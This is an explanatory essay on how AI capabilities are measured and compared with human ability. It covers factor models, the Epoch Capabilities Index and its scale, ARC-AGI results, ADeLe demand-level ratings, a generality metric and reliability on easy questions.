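| Agentic capabilities | Long programming and freelance tasks | About level with skilled generalists |
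| Legacy question answering | Older tests such as OpenBookQA | Unclear, because nobody had run the main tests on recent models |

The lab cautions that its science skill probably reflects breadth of recall more than the ability to do research. Every model since 2023 scored higher on it than all the human groups. Language models have read about all of chemistry, for example, while a chemist usually knows one part of it well. On one set of chemistry questions, chemists with PhDs scored 43% and the best model scored 81%.

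The four-skill version predicted scores much better than the one-skill version. The lab measured how much probability each version gave to each score when fitted to all the others. The sum of the logarithms of these probabilities was about 1,000 higher (standard error 33) with four skills than with one, and 191 higher than with three. This is strong evidence that one number leaves out real differences between test-takers. But only 52 of the scores belong to people, so most of the improvement must come from describing AI models better.

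### How far the four skills can be trusted

Only 6% of the cells in the lab's table contain a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores. With so little data, many combinations of skills and loadings fit almost equally well, much as the rotated factors did in the words-and-shapes example. When the lab repeated the calculation from different starting points, it got two different sets of skills.

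The lab needed two further assumptions to make them agree:

- More expert groups are at least as good as less expert ones on every skill. A domain expert, for example, is at least as good as a skilled generalist.
- New versions of an AI model tend to be better than the previous version. This is only a nudge, which the scores can override.

The first assumption is plausible for science questions but less so for grid puzzles, since a PhD in chemistry may not help anyone see a pattern in coloured squares. The lab's table has no scores for domain experts on any of the three benchmarks that best define fluid intelligence, so the claim that experts still lead AI on this skill depends heavily on the assumption.

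The second assumption most affects new models with few scores. It could make progress look steadier than it was, although the lab mostly left poorly measured models out of its forecasts. Together, the two assumptions improved the prediction score by 107, almost none of which came from the ordering of people.

Even with both assumptions, four of the ten final runs placed people differently. All ten runs identified the same skills and fitted the scores equally well, but these four put the human groups an average of 2.7 units lower on agentic capabilities and 0.7 units higher on fluid intelligence than the other six did. The best models had probably passed the average person on fluid intelligence in the six majority runs, but not in the other four. The minority runs also forecast that AI would soon pass every human group on agentic capabilities, while the majority forecast put committees of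 experts ahead until mid-2027.

The agentic comparison is especially weak because none of the human groups had a score on any of the three benchmarks that best define that skill. The nearest human result was on OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, where people unfamiliar with the software scored 72%. Giving a few dozen professionals the same long tasks would improve the comparison more than a better statistical method could.

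### Do newer models change the comparison?

AI models have improved quickly on the puzzles that made a single ranking impossible. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* estimated the average person's score on ARC-AGI-2 at 53% or lower and noted that GPT-5.2 had already beaten it. ARC Prize's *Results* for November 2026 show how much further models have come:

| Test-taker | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
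|---|---|---|
| Average person, as entered in the four-skill index | 77% | 60% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% |
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% |

ARC-AGI-1 is the original ARC-AGI. A panel of people still does slightly better on ARC-AGI-2, with close to 100%, but that figure measures what the group can do together, because it counts a task as solved if at least two of the people who tried it succeeded.

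The newest models therefore score higher than the average person on both the grid puzzles and the graduate science questions. On these benchmarks alone, a single number could now rank them against that person. A single number would still fail for GPT-5, and an index that covers several years has to rank older models too.

The high scores also weaken the lab's forecast that AI would match domain experts on fluid intelligence in spring 2027. Models may have done so already, but these puzzles are a poor way to tell, because the best models score above 90% and that leaves experts little room to do better.

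Researchers can restore the human advantage for a while by designing new puzzles. R&D World reports that when the interactive puzzles of ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, while human testers had shown that all of the puzzles could be solved. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that in July the model held the record on ARC-AGI-3 with only 30.2%, though it scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2.

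This advantage was also brief. By November, GPT-6.2 scored 100% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.7%, though *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) notes that GPT-6.2 needed a special test setup. According to R&D World, the earlier GPT-6 Astra, in a run with similar help, used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the levels it completed.

Smaller models still have the uneven profile. Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, well above the average person, but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Where people rank on a single scale therefore depends on which models researchers compare them with and how many of the benchmarks were designed to be easy for people and hard for AI.

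### Does the index have real units?

Even among AI models, a ranking doesn't show how far apart they are. Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. In August 2026 Gregory Lewis, writing with support from the research organisation Forethought, argued that the index puts models in order but isn't a true interval scale. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal steps always mean equal amounts. In Lewis's view, the ECI's steps are equal only because of the curve Epoch AI chose.

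Suppose three models score 50%, 88% and 98% on one benchmark with a slope of 1. The logistic curve puts them at 0, 1.99 and 3.89, so the second gap is almost as large as the first. If capability instead rose in a straight line with the score, the gaps would be 38 and 10 percentage points, so the second would be about a quarter of the first. Both curves put the models in the same order.

Ho and colleagues tried both kinds of curve on their data. The logistic curve explained 86.4% of the variance in scores and the straight line, cut off at 0% and 100%, explained 86.8%, so the fit gives no strong reason to prefer either. Lewis accepts that using a different curve for all the benchmarks probably wouldn't change the broad picture, because each model's position depends on many overlapping benchmarks.

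The more serious problem is that the scores would fit equally well if we stretched the whole scale. Define a new capability K = eᶜ and rewrite the formula as

expected score = σ(α(ln K − D))

Every prediction is the same as before. But three models evenly spaced at C = 1, 2 and 3 are now at K = 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1, so progress that was steady on C accelerates on K. We could reject K only by insisting that the original curve is the right one.

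Time horizons show how much this matters. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task takes skilled people and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Ho and colleagues found that a model's time horizon rises exponentially with its capability on their scale. Applying their conversion to three OpenAI models gives these rough figures:

| Model | Capability | Time horizon |
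|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (a later version) | 1.01 | 26 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 1.62 | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.61 | 2.6 hours |

On the capability scale, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is 1.6 times as large as the step before it. Measured by the length of tasks the models can do, in minutes, it is about 40 times as large. Lewis argues that neither ratio is the true one. Time has real units, but a model that can do tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as capable, just as someone with twice the vocabulary isn't twice as intelligent.

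IQ has the same limitation. Test makers usually convert people's ranks into scores that follow a bell curve, so the steps from 85 to 100 and from 130 to 145 are equal by design, but nobody has shown that they represent equal differences in intelligence.

Lewis also doubts the index's assumption that every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape. There is no obvious reason why scores on chess puzzles and long programming tasks should rise with capability in the same way. If each benchmark could have its own rising curve, the data would determine little more than the order of the models.

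This could affect claims about the speed of progress. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. Lewis suggests that part of the change may come from the benchmarks, because many new tests of mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning appeared at about the same time as models trained to reason at length. The index would then have begun giving more weight to what the new models did best. Lewis calls the evidence for this far from conclusive, and expects the acceleration to remain if a different curve is used. One reader proposed checking this more directly by scoring each model only on benchmarks older than the model.

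The best reply to Lewis is that an order and a forecast of scores are useful even without true intervals. A company that wants to know which of two models is likely to do better on a new programming test needs only their order. Predicting a particular score doesn't require true intervals either, since C and K give the same prediction. For example, Epoch AI can say that a model at 150 should score about 72% on ARC-AGI, whatever the true distance from 140 to 150 is.

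The index also predicts performance outside its own benchmarks. Ho and colleagues modelled the relationship between capability and time horizon using about 60% of the models that METR had tested, then checked it on the rest. Capability explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks that had enough data. An index can therefore predict performance better than most of the benchmarks it combines, even if its units are arbitrary.

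Forecasts of dates are less reliable, because a trend that is straight on one scale is curved on another. Suppose the best model is at C = 1, 2 and 3 in years 1, 2 and 3, and experts are at 5. A straight line puts AI level with experts in year 5. On the K scale, experts are at 148, and the model gained 12.7 in the last year. A straight line through the last two years would not reach the experts until year 13. The lab's dates for AI passing each human group depend on the choice of scale and on the sparse data about people.

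We can still prefer one scale because trends on it have continued in the past. Ho and colleagues tested this by projecting the trend in the best models' capabilities forward from September 2024. Their forecast was slightly too low over the following year, probably because reasoning models arrived just after the forecast period began.

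## Can ability be measured without comparing test-takers with one another?

Factor analysis and the Epoch Capabilities Index both score a test-taker relative to the others in the data. Adding stronger models to the sample lowers a model's factor score, even if its answers stay the same, and can also change the factors.

The height a high jumper clears does not depend on who else is competing. José Hernández-Orallo, a Spanish AI researcher, and several collaborators want measures of ability that are likewise independent of other test-takers. The idea comes from universal psychometrics, a programme they began in the early 2010s to measure people, animals and machines with the same concepts. Psychologists can compare a person with the human population, but machines have no natural population, and anyone can change their average score by uploading a thousand copies of a bad program.

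### Rating the tasks

Researchers can rate how much of each ability a task requires, called its demand level, instead of comparing test-takers. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". *Nature* published a later version of the paper in 2026.

ADeLe has eighteen scales. Eleven are for cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds. Five are for knowledge, such as natural science or everyday facts. The last two are for other sources of difficulty, namely how unlikely the question is to have appeared elsewhere and how long a competent person would need to answer it. A nineteenth number gives the chance that a guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

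Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more, and each level has a written description and three example tasks. A story about a character who looks for a marble where she left it, unaware that someone has moved it, might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for working with numbers.

To make level 3 in chemistry comparable to level 3 in logic, Zhou and colleagues used a rule of thumb based on education statistics. Under this rule, about one person in 10^(l − 1) should be able to do a task at level l. Nearly everyone should be able to do a level 1 task, one person in ten a level 2 task, one in a hundred a level 3 task and one in ten thousand a level 5 task.

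GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks on all eighteen scales. The ratings show that benchmarks often test something other than what their designers intended. For example, a civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning also makes considerable demands on several other abilities. In a later essay, the ADeLe Team compared the abilities that fourteen benchmarks are said to measure with those they actually measure. The overlap was at most 40%, and nine benchmarks had none.

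Benchmarks with the same label can also differ greatly in difficulty. *ADeLe*, an article by Microsoft, which employs some of the researchers, reports that the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" test and below 15% on another. This may be why studies disagree about whether models can reason.

### Reading ability off a curve

Once the questions have ratings, measuring a model takes four steps:

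1. Give the model all the questions and mark each answer right or wrong.
2. Choose a scale and keep only the questions on which no other demand is higher.
3. Plot the model's success rate at each level and fit a falling S-shaped curve.
4. Find the level at which the model has a 50% chance of success. That is its ability on the scale.

The second step matters because most questions require several abilities. If a physics question is rated 2 for scientific knowledge and 5 for mathematics, a wrong answer is only weak evidence about the model's knowledge of physics.

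The curve is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(s(d − θ)))

where d is the demand level, θ is the ability and s is how steeply success falls. This is item response theory turned around. The usual curve describes one question and many test-takers, but this one describes one test-taker and many questions.

Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science, based on 3,785 questions, of which it answered 62% correctly. If someone repeated each of the 699 level 5 questions 500 times, its overall score would fall below 40%, but its success rate at each level and its ability would stay the same.

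For the strongest models, the estimate depends partly on an assumption. Zhou and colleagues add an imaginary point at level 20, where they assume success is zero, and give it half the total weight when fitting the curve. A model that still gets most level-5 questions right never drops to 50% in the data, so the assumed point helps determine where its curve crosses 50%.

The study covered fifteen models from three families. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. Models trained to reason at length were better at logic, mathematics and understanding other minds, though only about 300 questions tested the last of these.

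### Predicting success on new questions

The ratings can also predict whether a model will answer a new question correctly. In the simplest case, suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question requires 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because its ability on the second scale is 2 and the question requires 4.

For their main predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees, on each model's past results. They compared it with two predictors that used the text of the question. One was a language model trained to make these predictions, and the other used word embeddings, which represent the meanings of words as lists of numbers.

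The table shows each predictor's AUROC, the chance that it gives a higher probability of success to a question the model gets right than to one the model gets wrong. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1.

| Questions to predict | Demand levels | Language model | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
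| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The demand levels have an advantage over the language model only on unfamiliar tasks. Once the questions had ratings, training with the demand levels took four seconds on a laptop processor, while training the language model took 300 hours on a graphics processor.

On new benchmarks, predictions were less accurate for reasoning models. The AUROC for OpenAI's o1 fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new ones. Zhou and colleagues blame a shortage of very hard questions and a training set that doesn't cover enough combinations of demands.

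Microsoft says the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. This figure probably comes from GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88, but AUROC is not the percentage of correct predictions, and the 0.88 was for new questions from familiar tasks. On new tasks, its AUROC was 0.85.

### The objection to factor studies

The ADeLe Team argues that factor analysis works for people because the structure of human abilities is stable and psychologists spent decades developing a wide range of tests. Neither is true of AI. Factor analysis also misses any ability that all models in a generation have or all lack. Studies have variously found one, two or three factors, a disagreement the team attributes to changing samples and narrow sets of benchmarks.

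The point about shared abilities is correct, as the crayon example showed. But changing samples and narrow benchmarks only partly explain why the studies disagree, because the studies also used different rules for choosing the number of factors.

The essay also says it is inconsistent to believe both that models have only one to three abilities and that they are "jagged", meaning much better at some things than others. Whether these beliefs are inconsistent depends on what a factor represents. If every model is good at chemistry and bad at counting objects, every model is jagged, but the models may still differ from one another mainly in overall level. Factor analysis would then find one large factor. That result is consistent with jaggedness, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that the models have only one ability.

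### Generality in a single system

Ordinary averages also don't show how evenly a system performs. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) defines generality as comprehensive performance up to some level of difficulty. It distinguishes this from capability, which is roughly the difficulty of the tasks a system can solve.

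Here are two invented systems that take the same tasks:

| System | Success at difficulty 0–5 | Success at difficulty 5–10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| B | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Suppose test-taker A can do every task up to difficulty 5, while test-taker B can do all the mathematics tasks, however hard, and none of the language tasks. If capability is the area under the curve of success against difficulty, both could have a capability of 5, but A is much more general.

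We can measure the difference by how gradually success falls as difficulty rises. Let ψ(h) be the success rate at difficulty h and C the capability. The spread is

S = √(2∫hψ(h)dh − C²)

For A, the spread is √(25 − 25) = 0, because its success rate drops from 100% to 0% all at once. For B, it is √(50 − 25) = 5. A smaller spread means greater generality.

This is different from *g*, which describes how test-takers in a group differ. A would be just as general if it were the only system in the world. A group of identical copies of A would have no *g*, because their scores wouldn't vary. But a group of jagged models that differed mainly in overall level would have a strong general factor, even though none of them was very general. So the AI general factor doesn't show that any particular model is general.

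The new measure also lets researchers ask whether the best AI systems are the most general. *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* (Hernández-Orallo, 2019) compares this idea with Spearman's suggestion that more able people have more specialised abilities.

The answer depends on how researchers define difficulty. A model might solve olympiad problems but miscount coffee mugs. If researchers call a task difficult when few people can do it, the model fails an easy task, so it isn't very general. If they call a task difficult when few models can do it, counting the mugs may be one of the hardest tasks, and the model looks more general.

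### Reliability on easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. One question is how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four closely related versions.

The five best models got 96–98% of the answers right on a single try, and 100% when one success in four tries was enough. But when a model had to get every version in a family right on all four tries, the average fell to 86%, with a range of 80.5% to 92.4%.

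The drop is smaller than it would be if the errors were independent of one another. In that case, a model that answers 97% of questions correctly would get all sixteen answers in a family right only 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 61% of the time. The real errors must be concentrated in some families. If 3% of all answers are wrong and they all fall in 14% of the families, those families average about three or four wrong answers out of sixteen. A user would therefore find the model reliable on most kinds of easy question and noticeably unreliable on a few.

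*Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers; 31% involved misjudging a position, direction or path, and 23% involved miscounting objects. Images appeared in 316 of the 544 questions, so those questions produced about twice as many errors each as the text-only ones, or more if they also led to errors that weren't visual. Letting models reason for longer helped much less with visual questions than with text-only ones.

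*HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses in visual tasks that people can do easily, using 2,876 questions on skills such as reading text in images and tracking objects.

Kelly and colleagues chose the original question for each family partly because at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. This left out easy questions that those models always answered correctly, so the 86% doesn't mean that the best models are unreliable on 14% of everyday tasks. People also make careless mistakes, so a fair comparison would require people to get all sixteen answers right too.

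A demand-level ability can hide the same problem, because it marks only the level at which a model succeeds half the time. Two models with an ability of 4.3 might succeed on 97% and 99.9% of level-1 questions, a difference that matters a lot to someone who wants to leave the model unsupervised. They would need the full curve to see it, because the eighteen ability scores leave it out.

### Are the scales really absolute?

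ADeLe measures each model without using the other models' scores, but its scales still depend on a population, because the levels refer to how many people can do a task. If schools taught programming to everyone, some programming tasks would move down a level even though the tasks hadn't changed. The levels are also estimates of how people would do, because nobody gave all 16,108 questions to a large sample of people.

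The definition also stops working at the highest levels because there are too few people. At level 10, one person in a billion can do the task. At level 11, it is one in ten billion, and fewer than ten billion people are alive today. Zhou and colleagues plan to extend the scales beyond 5, but they will need another way to define the highest levels, especially for problems that nobody has solved.

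They also describe the levels as a ratio scale, like length, so that level 6 is twice as demanding as level 3. But by their own rule of thumb, one person in a hundred can do a level-3 task and one in a hundred thousand can do a level-6 task, which is a thousandfold difference. The curve doesn't support a ratio scale either, since raising the demand by one level subtracts the same amount from the log-odds of success wherever you start. As with the Epoch index, the order of the models is more trustworthy than the distances between them.

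### Who chose the eighteen abilities?

Zhou and colleagues took most of their cognitive scales from an earlier list based on human psychology, research on animals, and AI. That list drew on Thurstone's primary abilities and CHC theory, so factor analysis of people's scores influenced the scales even though Zhou and colleagues don't use it on models.

Accurate predictions don't show that these are the right eighteen abilities. Using only the six most useful scales gave comparable results. The ADeLe Team says the initial choice of abilities isn't very important as long as researchers check which ones predict performance. That is sensible if the goal is prediction, but quite different lists could then work equally well. Some scales are also hard to separate in practice. Ratings for forming new concepts correlated above 0.8 with ratings on two other scales.

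A bigger problem is that the scales reflect what people find difficult. The missing-letter question "do_r" would get a low rating because people find it easy, even if it is hard for a language model. *Humanity's First Exam* consists entirely of questions that should be easy for people, and good models still get some of them wrong. The first version of ADeLe covers only text, so it has no scale for the visual skills behind most of those errors. Researchers can add one, but they have to know about a weakness before they can write a scale for it.

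### Can an AI model rate the questions?

To check GPT-4o's ratings, five of the researchers rated 50 questions for each scale, with three people rating each question, and then settled their disagreements. They measured agreement with an index that is 1 when ratings match and 0 when ratings differ as much as random ones. GPT-4o's average agreement with the final human ratings was 0.86. The researchers' average agreement with one another before discussion was 0.83.

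The ratings agree less closely than these numbers suggest. On a scale with six levels, an index of 0.86 means that the two ratings typically differ by about one level, which is a tenfold difference in how many people could do the task. Random errors of this size matter less when thousands of questions contribute to a curve, but systematic errors, such as GPT-5.4's tendency to rate questions as too easy, don't cancel out. The human raters had also helped develop the method, so outside raters would be a stronger check.

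GPT-4o was also one of the fifteen models tested, and it helped mark the answers. It might have rated questions as easy because they were easy for it, which would make its own results easier to predict. Its results were the most predictable (0.88), but Llama-3.1-405B's were almost as predictable (0.87), so any advantage was probably small.

Other researchers already use the scales. *Scales++* (2025) uses GPT-4o's ratings on sixteen of them to choose smaller sets of test questions. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses the ratings in a study of models' propensities, meaning what models tend to do rather than what they can do. A systematic error in the ratings could therefore affect more than one method.

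### Would a factor model predict as well?

Zhou and colleagues' main comparisons don't include a factor model. They point out that ordinary item response theory can't predict success on a new question, because it estimates a question's difficulty from other test-takers' answers. Demand levels don't have this limitation, which is an advantage for a company that wants to know whether a model can handle a new kind of work.

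But researchers often have other models' answers. They could hide one model's answers to a whole benchmark, then predict them once from the demand levels and once from a factor model fitted to the other models' answers. Existing results don't show which method would predict better, because Zhu's factor models predicted total benchmark scores rather than answers to single questions.

It's also unclear how much of ADeLe's accuracy comes from having separate abilities. Some questions are harder than others for almost every model, and a predictor could do quite well just by recognising them. An older method, the linear logistic test model, could test this. It calculates a question's difficulty from its demands:

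b = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₁₈d₁₈

The weights w are the same for every model, and each model has a single general ability, which is compared with b. If this version predicted performance on new benchmarks as well as the eighteen-ability profiles do, one general ability would be enough to describe the models, though the demand ratings would still be useful. If the profiles predicted better, that would be good evidence that models differ in more than general ability.
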